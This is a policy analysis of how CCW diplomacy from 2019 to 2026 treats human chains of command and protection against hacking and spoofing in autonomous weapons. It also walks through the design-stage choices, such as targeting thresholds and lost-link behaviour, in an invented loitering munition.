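# Human chains of command in the design of autonomous weapons, and their protection against hacking and spoofing

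## Autonomous weapons, chains of command and the two principles of 2019

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated since 2014 whether such weapons need specific rules, mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In November 2019 the treaty's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which appear in an annex to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). One calls for accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control. Another concerns security against hacking and data spoofing when a state develops or acquires a weapon. Each is a single sentence, and together they give too little detail for a designer to know what to build.

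### What makes a weapon autonomous

The draft definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening during those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The same reading appears in a United Nations transcript of the group's last session in 2026. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person fixes a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to strike.

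An autonomous weapon "selects" a target by a process closer to matching than to choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes this process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, or acoustic and electromagnetic signals. The system compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the use of force.

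A close-in weapon system is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it fires at objects whose flight resembles that of an incoming missile, without anyone approving the shot. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a pilot at a ground station watches the video, picks out a vehicle and releases the missile. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its human operator.

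The ICRC's definition also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, as well as software that only advises people about targets. The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. The ICRC treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine goes off when its sensor registers a footstep or a vehicle, regardless of who triggers it.

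The person who activates an autonomous weapon therefore approves a description of a target rather than a particular object, and may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Some governments accept this within limits. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that an operator can lawfully use such a weapon without having a specific target in mind. Its example is a system that protects a vehicle by shooting down incoming projectiles, provided the system is reliable enough to direct force only at projectiles. This condition is important because an enemy will try to make the system perform badly.

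According to the ICRC, armed forces today generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. The weapons often operate from a fixed position and are almost always supervised by an operator who can cancel the attack. The ICRC fears that these limits are eroding, and points to a growing range of targets, work on swarms, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to attack.

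### Command without control

Command and control are different things, though soldiers often use the words together. Command is authority combined with accountability, and a chain of command is the ordered line of people who may give orders, must supervise those below them and answer for the result. Control is the practical ability to set, foresee, limit and stop what a weapon does. A government can give someone command by appointing them, but that person has control only if it has been engineered.

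Suppose a brigade commander orders a captain to launch a loitering munition against air-defence radars in a valley. The captain has the authority, follows the procedure and logs the launch. The munition flies beyond the range of its radio link. Ten minutes later, a civilian airfield in the same valley switches on a radar that resembles the target profile. An inquiry could identify and summon everyone in the chain of command, but none of them can now control the munition or call it back.

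The captain would have needed the three things that ICRC (2019) listed for a person to supervise an autonomous system and step in: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls. All three depended heavily on choices that engineers and their customers had made years before the launch about what the display would show, how quickly the weapon would act and whether it would carry a radio that worked at that distance.

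A commander can also exercise control before launch by setting mission parameters, which limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) reports that several delegations considered such limits relevant to whether a use of the weapon could be lawful. Several held that human control required the ability to intervene after activation. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point beyond which intervention is impossible, which is true of an artillery shell as soon as it leaves the barrel. The delegations found no concept of human control that they all considered useful, but the summary stresses that every weapon must continue to operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

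States could agree on the phrase "human command and control" more easily than on the ability to exercise it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the American delegation, which had long preferred "human judgement", insisted on deleting "human control" as a stand-alone term from the group's 2019 report. "Human command and control" stayed in the principles that accompanied the report. The phrase may not amount to a promise of practical control, since some of the states that accepted it may have had little more in mind than the ordinary military hierarchy.

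Richard Moyes identified the danger in this in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). (Article 36 is a British non-profit that shares its name with a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons.) He wrote that a commander may be accountable because the institution has put him in charge, yet not reasonably responsible for what happened, because the institution had authorised a system with excessive scope for action. Moyes attributed this problem to the human structure that approved the arrangement, well before any particular attack, rather than to the technology.

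### The principles and their standing

The CCW prohibits or restricts particular conventional weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Informal talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all the parties, observer states and non-governmental organisations. In 2018 it agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction.

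The principles are not treaty law. The states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and Moyes read them as guidance for further talks rather than as a policy. The expert group's final report of September 2026 dropped references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument. Its legal nature remains open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

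Five of the eleven bear directly on how a state designs and acquires a weapon. The letters are those of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties:

- (b) "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system".
- (d) States must ensure accountability for "developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system" under the international law that applies. One means to this is "the operation of such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control".
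- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This is the duty of legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already imposes on the parties to that protocol.
- (f) When developing or acquiring new systems in this field, states should consider physical security and "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)". They should also consider the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapon and the risk of proliferation.
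- (g) Whenever a weapon uses emerging technologies, states should assess the risks and take measures to reduce them throughout its "design, development, testing and deployment cycle".

Among the eleven principles, the word "design" appears only in (g), though the "entire life cycle" in (b) clearly includes the design stage. That stage runs from the first statement of requirements to the approval to field the weapon, and each material modification reopens it. The principles use "must" for responsibility, accountability and legal review, but "should" for security safeguards and risk assessment.

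### Accountability for developing, a chain of command for operating

Principle (d) covers developing, deploying and using weapons, but it applies the chain of command only to "the operation of such systems". An officer who launches a weapon is in such a chain. The official who wrote the requirement for it, the engineer who chose its sensor and the manager who accepted its test results may not be in any military chain, and some of them will work for a private company.

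On a more generous reading, the chain of command is one way of ensuring accountability, because the principle introduces it with the word "including", and states remain free to find other ways for the development phase. But the principle lists no others. For developers it contains only the general phrase about applicable international law, so each state has to work out for itself who answers to whom.

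In its 2020 comments on principle (b), the United States counted designers, developers and officials who authorise acquisition, along with commanders and operators, among the individuals responsible for their own decisions. The comments make clear that responsibility starts early, but they cover only decisions "governed by IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict). The American paper does not settle whether choosing a cheaper receiver or a shorter test programme is such a decision.

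The paper's comments on principle (d) concern operations. For accountability, it proposes a clear operational chain of command, military law and discipline, the reporting and investigation of incidents, and punishment where appropriate. For the use of weapons, it adds rigorous testing and training, along with doctrine against which a state can hold commanders and operators to account. Testing happens before fielding, but the paper includes it here so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon is likely to do. Although the paper names the designer as responsible under (b), it proposes no corresponding procedure for designers under (d).

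In 2019, Australia came close to proposing that the chain of command be extended backwards with its "system of control", under which people direct military capabilities through design, development, training and use. Article 36 was wary of the idea. Moyes thought that the Australian paper, and a British one before it, folded the problem into a broad set of bureaucratic procedures, and he warned that responsibility and accountability could be spread so widely that neither falls on anyone. The worry is a good one, because when many people sign a file, the signatures can protect all of them from blame. An extended chain would improve on the present one only if it tied particular people to particular decisions, and principle (d) does not require this.

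### Security that states "should consider"

Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to a system's software, data or command link. An intruder who gets into a crew's mission-planning computer and widens the area in which a munition may strike has hacked the weapon. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals or data that it accepts as real. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone above a village calculate that it is above a firing range ten kilometres away. Jamming, a cruder method, drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. Noise on a radio channel, for instance, can block an operator's order to abort.

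These attacks connect principle (f) with principle (d), because each can separate command from control. A hacker gains some control of the weapon without having authority to command it. Spoofing can leave the chain of command and the radio link intact but make the weapon carry out a genuine order in the wrong place or against the wrong target. Jamming takes control from the operator without giving it to anyone else. Principle (f) mentions hacking and data spoofing but not jamming, although the word "including" leaves room for it.

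It is hard to tell from the text what a state must do about any of this. Safeguards "should be considered", and the non-physical ones should be "appropriate". The principle does not set a standard for how much protection is enough, such as a kind of attacker that the weapon must withstand or a failure rate that would bar it from service. It also does not identify who should consider the safeguards. A ministry that discussed cyber-security at one meeting, recorded the discussion and changed nothing could claim to have followed the principle. Because the principle applies to "new" systems, it is also unclear whether it covers a software update to a weapon already in service.

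Loose wording has some merit, because weapons differ, methods of attack change quickly, and a technical standard that 128 governments had to accept by consensus would probably be weak or out of date. Article 36 complained that the paragraph could apply to any weapons system and merely expresses a general need for states to manage access to their arms. That is a fair description of the wording, but false data matter more to an autonomous weapon than to most others. A drone pilot who sees a school on the screen where the map shows a depot can hold fire, whereas an autonomous weapon acts on its sensor readings with no such check unless its designers built one in. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing among the dangers that make these weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

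The American commentary discusses most of the principles at length but (f) in only one short paragraph. It cites the then-current version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. That version required designers to build in safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance, meaning the protection of data and the systems that handle them. These measures were meant to limit the consequences of losing the weapon to unauthorised parties or of an unintended engagement (the use of force against something the commander or operator did not intend to attack). The directive is more specific than the principle because it names safeguards to be built. But the quoted passage also relies on the word "appropriate", and the commentary does not explain how strong an attack the safeguards must withstand.

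## What states have agreed since 2019, and what they removed

In 2023 the CCW's member states gave the expert group three years to formulate the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. He told a preparatory committee in September 2026 that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

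The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the stages of the text: a draft of 18 December 2025, another of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, which probably explains why he dates the adoption to the 4th and Human Rights Watch dates it to the 5th.

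Much of the evidence about the bargaining comes from meeting transcripts. The United Nations makes them by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the wording may not be exactly what a speaker said.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 linked command to design more closely than the 2019 principles had. Paragraph 7A of its third part called on states to ensure that autonomous weapons operate under a responsible chain of command and control, including by having a human assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Under paragraph 8, these measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use of LAWS". A later part called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the weapon's life cycle.

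A designer could have worked from this draft. Under it, a ministry that bought a munition without a display of what its engagement function would do could no longer treat command as a matter only for the unit that fires it. But a duty to take something into account is as weak as the duty to consider it in principle (f), and a project team could comply on paper and still choose the cheaper display. The draft also did not say who had to do this, and it did not include designers or procurement officials in the chain of command.

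The draft's accountability clause was narrower than principle (d). It required individual accountability for means or methods of warfare "involving the use of LAWS", and the word "developing" had been removed months before the final negotiations. The word "individual" was an improvement and partly addressed Article 36's concern about diffuse responsibility. The draft also kept the substance of principle (b), including its reference to the whole life cycle.

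The December draft contained no clause on hacking, spoofing or cyber-security. It also did not cover the physical security of the weapons or the risk that terrorist groups acquire them, both of which principle (f) mentions. A state would have had to derive any security requirement from clauses written for other purposes.

The most promising of these clauses prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. A commander who knows that enemy transmitters can shift the position a munition calculates may be unable to anticipate where it will strike, in which case the clause could forbid the launch. But the munition's designer, working years earlier, could not have learned from the clause how much false data the receiver had to withstand.

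Other clauses fitted the problem less well. States were to ensure that the system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. This clause was aimed at weapons that rewrite their limits by learning during a mission. It did not require the person intervening to have any authority, so an intruder who widened the permitted area would also count as human intervention. Another measure called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. An onboard timer still works when an enemy jams the radio, whereas an abort order may not arrive, but the "and/or" let a state rely on the order alone.

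The draft's measures on data covered "unintended bias", which excludes data poisoning because poisoning is deliberate. Its measures to reduce the risk of unintended engagements were understandable interfaces, guidance and training, all of which concern the crew. The American directive that the United States had cited in 2020 also included anti-tamper mechanisms among its measures against that risk. The draft's provisions on testing included realistic simulations of use in operational environments. A realistic simulation of war would include an enemy trying to deceive the weapon, but a ministry could comply with the wording without simulating such an enemy.

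### What changed before adoption

By July the text included stricter requirements for designers. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft report whose paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how an autonomous weapon operates. None of these four terms appears in the December draft. Traceability, on an ordinary reading, would mean that the weapon records enough for investigators to work out why it fired, which would also help them tell a bad order from a forged one. The ICRC urged states to keep the requirement in paragraph 39(c) because, together with the rule on anticipating effects, it put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

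On 1 September, in the last week of talks, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked states to preserve oversight by a "responsible chain of command", limits on each operation, assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). She also asked them to keep the four terms, including predictability.

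Two days later the chair circulated a revision and explained it paragraph by paragraph, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other matters. He had found no acceptable verb for it, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Under the manufacturing provision in the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. This was the draft's only prohibition that applied before anyone used a weapon. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected later work to deal with the issue.

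The revision kept some contested terminology in paragraph 39, apparently including the four terms. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard this terminology as agreed language in the law of armed conflict, but he kept it, with clarifications, because many others considered it important. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that day, along with the "responsible human chain of command and control", so reliability was still in the text about a day and a half before the text's adoption.

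Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version removed the references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate gave a similar account of the timing the following week, telling the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not name the delegations.

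The chair's presentation to the committee fits most of this. He described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, and he did not mention the four terms. He also referred to measures for reducing risk "at various stages of the life cycle", so the text seems to still cover the life cycle in some form, without the explicit references to design and development. Human Rights Watch may have overstated one loss. It reports that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, but the chair spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include other bodies of law.

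The Review Conference later endorsed the adopted elements. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference, summarises them. The table compares that summary and Human Rights Watch's account with the two earlier texts.

| Matter | Principles of 2019 | Draft of December 2025 | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Operation within a responsible chain of human command and control | The same, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Operation under responsible human command and control, according to 日本時事新聞; no reference to ethics, according to Human Rights Watch |
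| Design and development | Accountability for developing; risk assessment from design onwards | All measures "must be taken into account" in design and development | No references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Stopping the weapon | No provision | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Deactivation or neutralisation as far as possible, according to 日本時事新聞 |
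| Hacking and spoofing | States "should" consider appropriate safeguards | No provision | No provision mentioned in either account |

States kept the reference to the chain of command in every round, always in connection with the operation of the weapon. They removed the sentence that had extended it to the weapon's design. The qualification on deactivation also matters to designers, because "as far as possible" could be used to argue that a stop function was too heavy, too expensive or too easy for an enemy to exploit.

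The talks did produce two gains at the design stage. The December draft used "should" for legal reviews, but by the last evening the paragraph on them used "must", judging from Turkey's statement in the United Nations transcript. The chair also recorded that evening that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's primary function or on the purpose for which its makers had designed it. A manufacturer could therefore not keep a munition outside the definition by describing its autonomous mode as a backup.

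The adopted text probably has no clause on security, and the late changes are probably not the reason, since the December draft had no such clause either. Human Rights Watch does not count security among the losses, and the chair did not mention it among the results. The leading advocates of stricter rules did not press for it in their papers for the final session. The ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Human Rights Watch wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people and the text to refer to human rights law. Armenia came closest to raising the other half of principle (f) when it regretted that the revision of 3 September did not address the transfer and possible diversion of these systems.

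Principle (f), which the states endorsed in 2019, still stands because the new elements do not repeal it. But in seven years of further work, the states have added nothing visible to its single sentence on hacking and spoofing.

### Judgement exercised through design

The deletions are odd in one respect, because several governments that resist constant human control rely on design to explain how humans stay in charge. This argument came up earlier in the final week, in a debate on the human control paragraphs recorded in another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

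Delegations discussed a proposal, apparently Ireland's, that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no operator could understand the situation and intervene meaningfully in time. Singapore also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because the law judges an attacker by what was foreseeable.

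Israel said a person could exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Canada spoke of direct and indirect control, before or during an attack. The United Kingdom warned that focusing on responsibility at only one point in the life cycle would miss an important category of governance and control.

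Israel's argument has considerable merit. When a close-in gun fires at a missile, the engineers who defined what an incoming missile looks like on radar have contributed far more to the choice of that target than the sailor who switched on automatic mode. But if the engineers' work counts as part of the human judgement that the law requires, it matters who they were, what they knew about the law and who approved their choices. The argument therefore strongly supports putting the design stage under a chain of command, although Israel did not draw that conclusion.

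Bangladesh worried that the reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or procedural, and that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. A person could satisfy a loose test of indirect control by signing a target profile five years before a war.

The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Unlike Bangladesh, the ICRC read "can" to mean that a user must be able to take the measures, even if he or she does not take them every time. On that reading, "can" is a design requirement. An officer can restrict a munition to one valley for twenty minutes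 only if its makers included settings for area and time, and if the munition obeys them even when its navigation signal is false.

The delegations also argued over word order. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", which the chair changed to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over the system. Greece accepted it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, while Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The order matters little to a designer, because neither version specifies which functions a person must be able to stop, or how quickly.

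### Why some governments resist more detail

The United States has opposed fixed formulas such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at every stage of a weapon's life, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. In a paper of 4 November 2026 for the Review Conference, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued for a non-binding document that states could apply at once, without waiting for ratifications, and revise as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

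The objection about revision has some merit for security standards, which go out of date quickly. It is weaker for rules on command, because a requirement that a named official approve a target profile would still apply when new sensors were introduced. A treaty could set out that duty and leave the technical standard to an annex or national practice.

Russia's objection goes further. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory committee that international law already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence and that he saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. Russia accepts human control as an important element of compliance but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Under that approach, two governments could both claim to exercise human control even if one required a working abort link and the other only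 a launch order.

Turkey explained its terms for joining the consensus a few hours before the adoption. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it stated that "must" in the text reflected each state's existing obligations and created no new ones. It said that references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct control in every phase of use. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that the report must not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

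The concern about secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who obtains a weapon's source code or training data can look for ways to fool it. Yet an examiner who is not allowed to see the code or data will struggle to find out whether someone has tampered with them. Turkey's statement appears to concern demands from outside and does not prevent a defence ministry from requiring its own contractors to give it access. It also records one state's understanding and does not bind the others. The December draft had already partly addressed such worries by encouraging only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal review, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

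The states that want a treaty argue that more discussion will not narrow the remaining disagreements. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria told the preparatory committee that many different national approaches and interpretations would undermine the application of international law. In the debate on human control, Panama had argued that the concept was needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law. Both arguments apply directly to the design stage, where national practice is hardest for outsiders to see.

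### The mandate of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st and considered competing proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end. The United States proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of a non-binding document due by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

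The conference chose a course between them. According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the adopted final document, the expert group is to draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature" and report to the parties' meeting in 2028. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states implement that law, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

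This is more than the previous mandate allowed, because the group now has to write the instrument itself, not only its elements. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. She also acknowledged its limits, since the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

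The expert group decides by consensus, which will limit what it can write about design and security. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The expert group cannot outvote them, and the events of September suggest that references to design are among the first things cut when time runs short.

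The mandate leaves room for a clause on either subject. Protection against hacking and spoofing would fit easily under measures that help states to implement the law, since a commander cannot direct an attack at a military target if someone else controls the weapon or falsifies its position. A delegation would have to propose such a clause and explain why the 2019 wording is inadequate. Even a binding agreement would apply only to the states that joined it. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which many regard as a model of banning a weapon before its use, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself.

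## The decisions taken at the design stage, and who would sign for them

Any clause on design would have to identify the decisions it covers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) observes that people set the parameters for identifying, selecting and engaging targets over a long period, from the design stage until someone activates the weapon. Several people along the chain of command and control take part, not only the end user. They can make parts of the decision to use force much earlier than with older weapons, and they have to rely on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack.

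An invented example can show where those assumptions enter. Suppose an army wants to destroy the vehicles carrying the radars that guide enemy anti-aircraft missiles. It orders a loitering munition that can circle over an area for up to two hours. A crew launches it from a truck. A receiver on board picks up radar signals, and an infrared camera films the vehicles below. Software compares the readings with a target profile and gives each object a score between 0 and 1. When a score exceeds a set threshold, the munition dives on the object and explodes. An operator can watch the camera picture and cancel the dive if the radio link works. Weapons of this general kind already exist, such as Israel's Harpy NG, which attacks radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

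Seven design decisions largely determine what the invented munition will hit: the requirement, the target profile, the training data, the decision threshold, the limits on area and time, the operator's interface, and the munition's behaviour when it loses contact. Procurement systems differ, and the 2019 principles do not assign these decisions to anyone. Typically, the branch of the armed forces that wants the weapon (the military sponsor) states the need, a programme manager in the defence ministry runs the purchase, and a contractor's engineers work out the details.

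### The requirement, the target profile and the training data

The sponsor's staff officers write the requirement. For this munition, it might call for detecting at least 90% of the radar vehicles in an area, by day or night, even where the enemy jams the radio link. The jamming condition commits the army to a weapon that will sometimes attack when nobody can cancel the dive, although the officer who wrote it may have been thinking only about enemy transmitters. The consequences of the 90% figure emerge when an engineer sets the threshold. A commander in the field can't change the figure or the jamming condition, and can only hold the munition back and use another weapon, if there is one.

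The target profile defines "radar vehicle" by quantities that sensors can measure, such as the frequency and rhythm of the radar pulses, the length of the vehicle and the heat of its generator. Intelligence staff supply what they know about the enemy's equipment, engineers choose the features and their ranges, and the programme manager approves the specification. If the enemy modifies its radars, an engineer may widen the frequency range so that the munition still recognises them. The wider range may also cover a mobile weather radar at a civilian airfield, but the programme manager may see only a list of enemy equipment, which does not include the weather radar. A commander can often choose among the profiles that the designers have loaded, or switch some off, but cannot change the profiles themselves.

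If the engineers use machine learning, they give the software thousands of labelled images and signals instead of writing out the whole profile. The software derives a statistical pattern that separates radar vehicles from everything else in the set. A set with plenty of tanks and lorries but no television vans or drilling rigs gives the software no basis for telling a mast from a radar antenna. An engineer or a subcontractor usually chooses the examples, and an officer may never look at them. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) warns that autonomous systems cannot adapt to situations that the programmer did not foresee and plan for at the design stage. The commander cannot alter the data either, and could keep the munition away from a town full of television vans only after learning that the training set had none.

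### The threshold

The threshold is the score above which the munition attacks. Lowering it makes the munition miss fewer radar vehicles but attack more objects that are not radar vehicles. With the same sensors and software, the engineers cannot reduce one error rate without raising the other.

Suppose the army's munitions examine 1,000 objects during a campaign, of which 20 are enemy radar vehicles. The engineers can offer two settings.

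| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets detected | 95% | 80% |
| Other objects mistaken for targets | 2% | 0.1% |
| Correct selections | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong selections | about 20 of 980 | about 1 of 980 |
| Correct selections as a share of all selections | about 49% | about 94% |

There are 49 other objects for every radar vehicle, so a false alarm rate of 2% produces about one false alarm for every radar vehicle. In general, with T targets, N other objects, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of selections that are correct is dT / (dT + fN). Each munition can strike only once, so if a crew launches one on the loose setting and it strikes, there is roughly an even chance that it hits something other than a radar vehicle. On the strict setting, the chance is about one in seventeen.

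Moving from the strict setting to the loose one selects three more radar vehicles and adds about 19 wrong selections, or roughly six for each extra radar. The sponsor may have a serious reason to want those three, because a surviving radar can guide missiles at crewed aircraft. But a burnt-out lorry and a bus count equally in the false alarm rate. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they cannot determine by measurement whether six wrong strikes are acceptable for one more radar. That is a decision about the use of force, and the law limits what a commander may decide.

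In this programme, the choice between the strict and loose settings may be made without anyone noticing. The requirement was to detect at least 90% of the radar vehicles, with no limit on false alarms. Only the loose setting meets this requirement, so an engineer who follows the contract will choose it. The staff officer who wrote "90%" did not discuss wrong strikes, and the engineer had no authority to do so.

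The result also depends heavily on where the army uses the munition. On a test range with 50 radar vehicles and 50 other objects, the loose setting would give about 47 correct selections and one wrong one, and the testers could truthfully report that 98% of selections were correct. In a district with only two radar vehicles among 1,000 objects, about 9% of the munition's selections would be correct on the same setting. These figures assume that the error rates from the tests hold in the field, where an enemy with decoys will try to raise them.

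If the designers fix the threshold in the software, the commander cannot change it. If they offer a loose and a strict setting, the commander can use the loose one over an empty desert and the strict one near a town. This improves control only if the commander knows the error rates and roughly how many other objects are in the area. A commander who has just lost two aircraft may also leave the munition on the loose setting everywhere.

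### Limits, displays and lost contact

According to SIPRI, commanders have most influence over area and time, which they can restrict on every existing autonomous weapon. Designers still decide which settings exist and how fine they are. If the smallest area the munition accepts is a circle 20 kilometres across, a commander cannot confine it to a valley five kilometres wide. The limits also affect the number of mistakes. On the loose setting, the munition is expected to make one wrong selection for every 50 additional objects it examines, so doubling the search area can double the errors without any change to the threshold.

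The operator's interface determines whether a person can catch those errors. The contractor's engineers usually design it, within any limits the requirement sets on crew numbers. They decide whether the screen shows the camera picture or only a symbol, how many munitions one operator watches, and how many seconds pass between the alert and the dive. A commander can assign more operators but cannot give them a camera picture if the munition does not transmit one.

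SIPRI explains that people supervise automated systems badly because human attention is neither constant nor consistent. Operators who believe a system is reliable check it less. Operators who have seen many false alarms, or who misread a confusing display, may distrust the system and ignore correct information or override it without good reason. SIPRI's example of such distrust is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. It attributes two incidents in 2003, in which American Patriot air-defence systems hit friendly forces, to operators who had dropped out of the loop and could not understand the situation again in time.

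Both habits could affect operators of the invented munition, depending on the threshold. On the loose setting, about half the alerts are false, and an operator may start cancelling good attacks or stop taking the alerts seriously. On the strict setting, an operator who has seen sixteen correct alerts in a row is poorly prepared to notice that the seventeenth is a weather radar. An official who approves the threshold because the operator can always cancel is therefore relying on the interface, and should know how well real operators performed with it.

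The munition also needs an instruction for what to do if it loses contact with its operator. It could continue its attack, circle until the link returns, fly to a safe area, or disable itself. SIPRI notes that some existing weapons deactivate, cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations outside their programming. In the invented programme, the sponsor has already demanded a weapon that works under jamming, so the engineers will probably make "continue" the default. The commander can choose a different response before launch only if the engineers build in that option, and cannot change anything once the link is lost.

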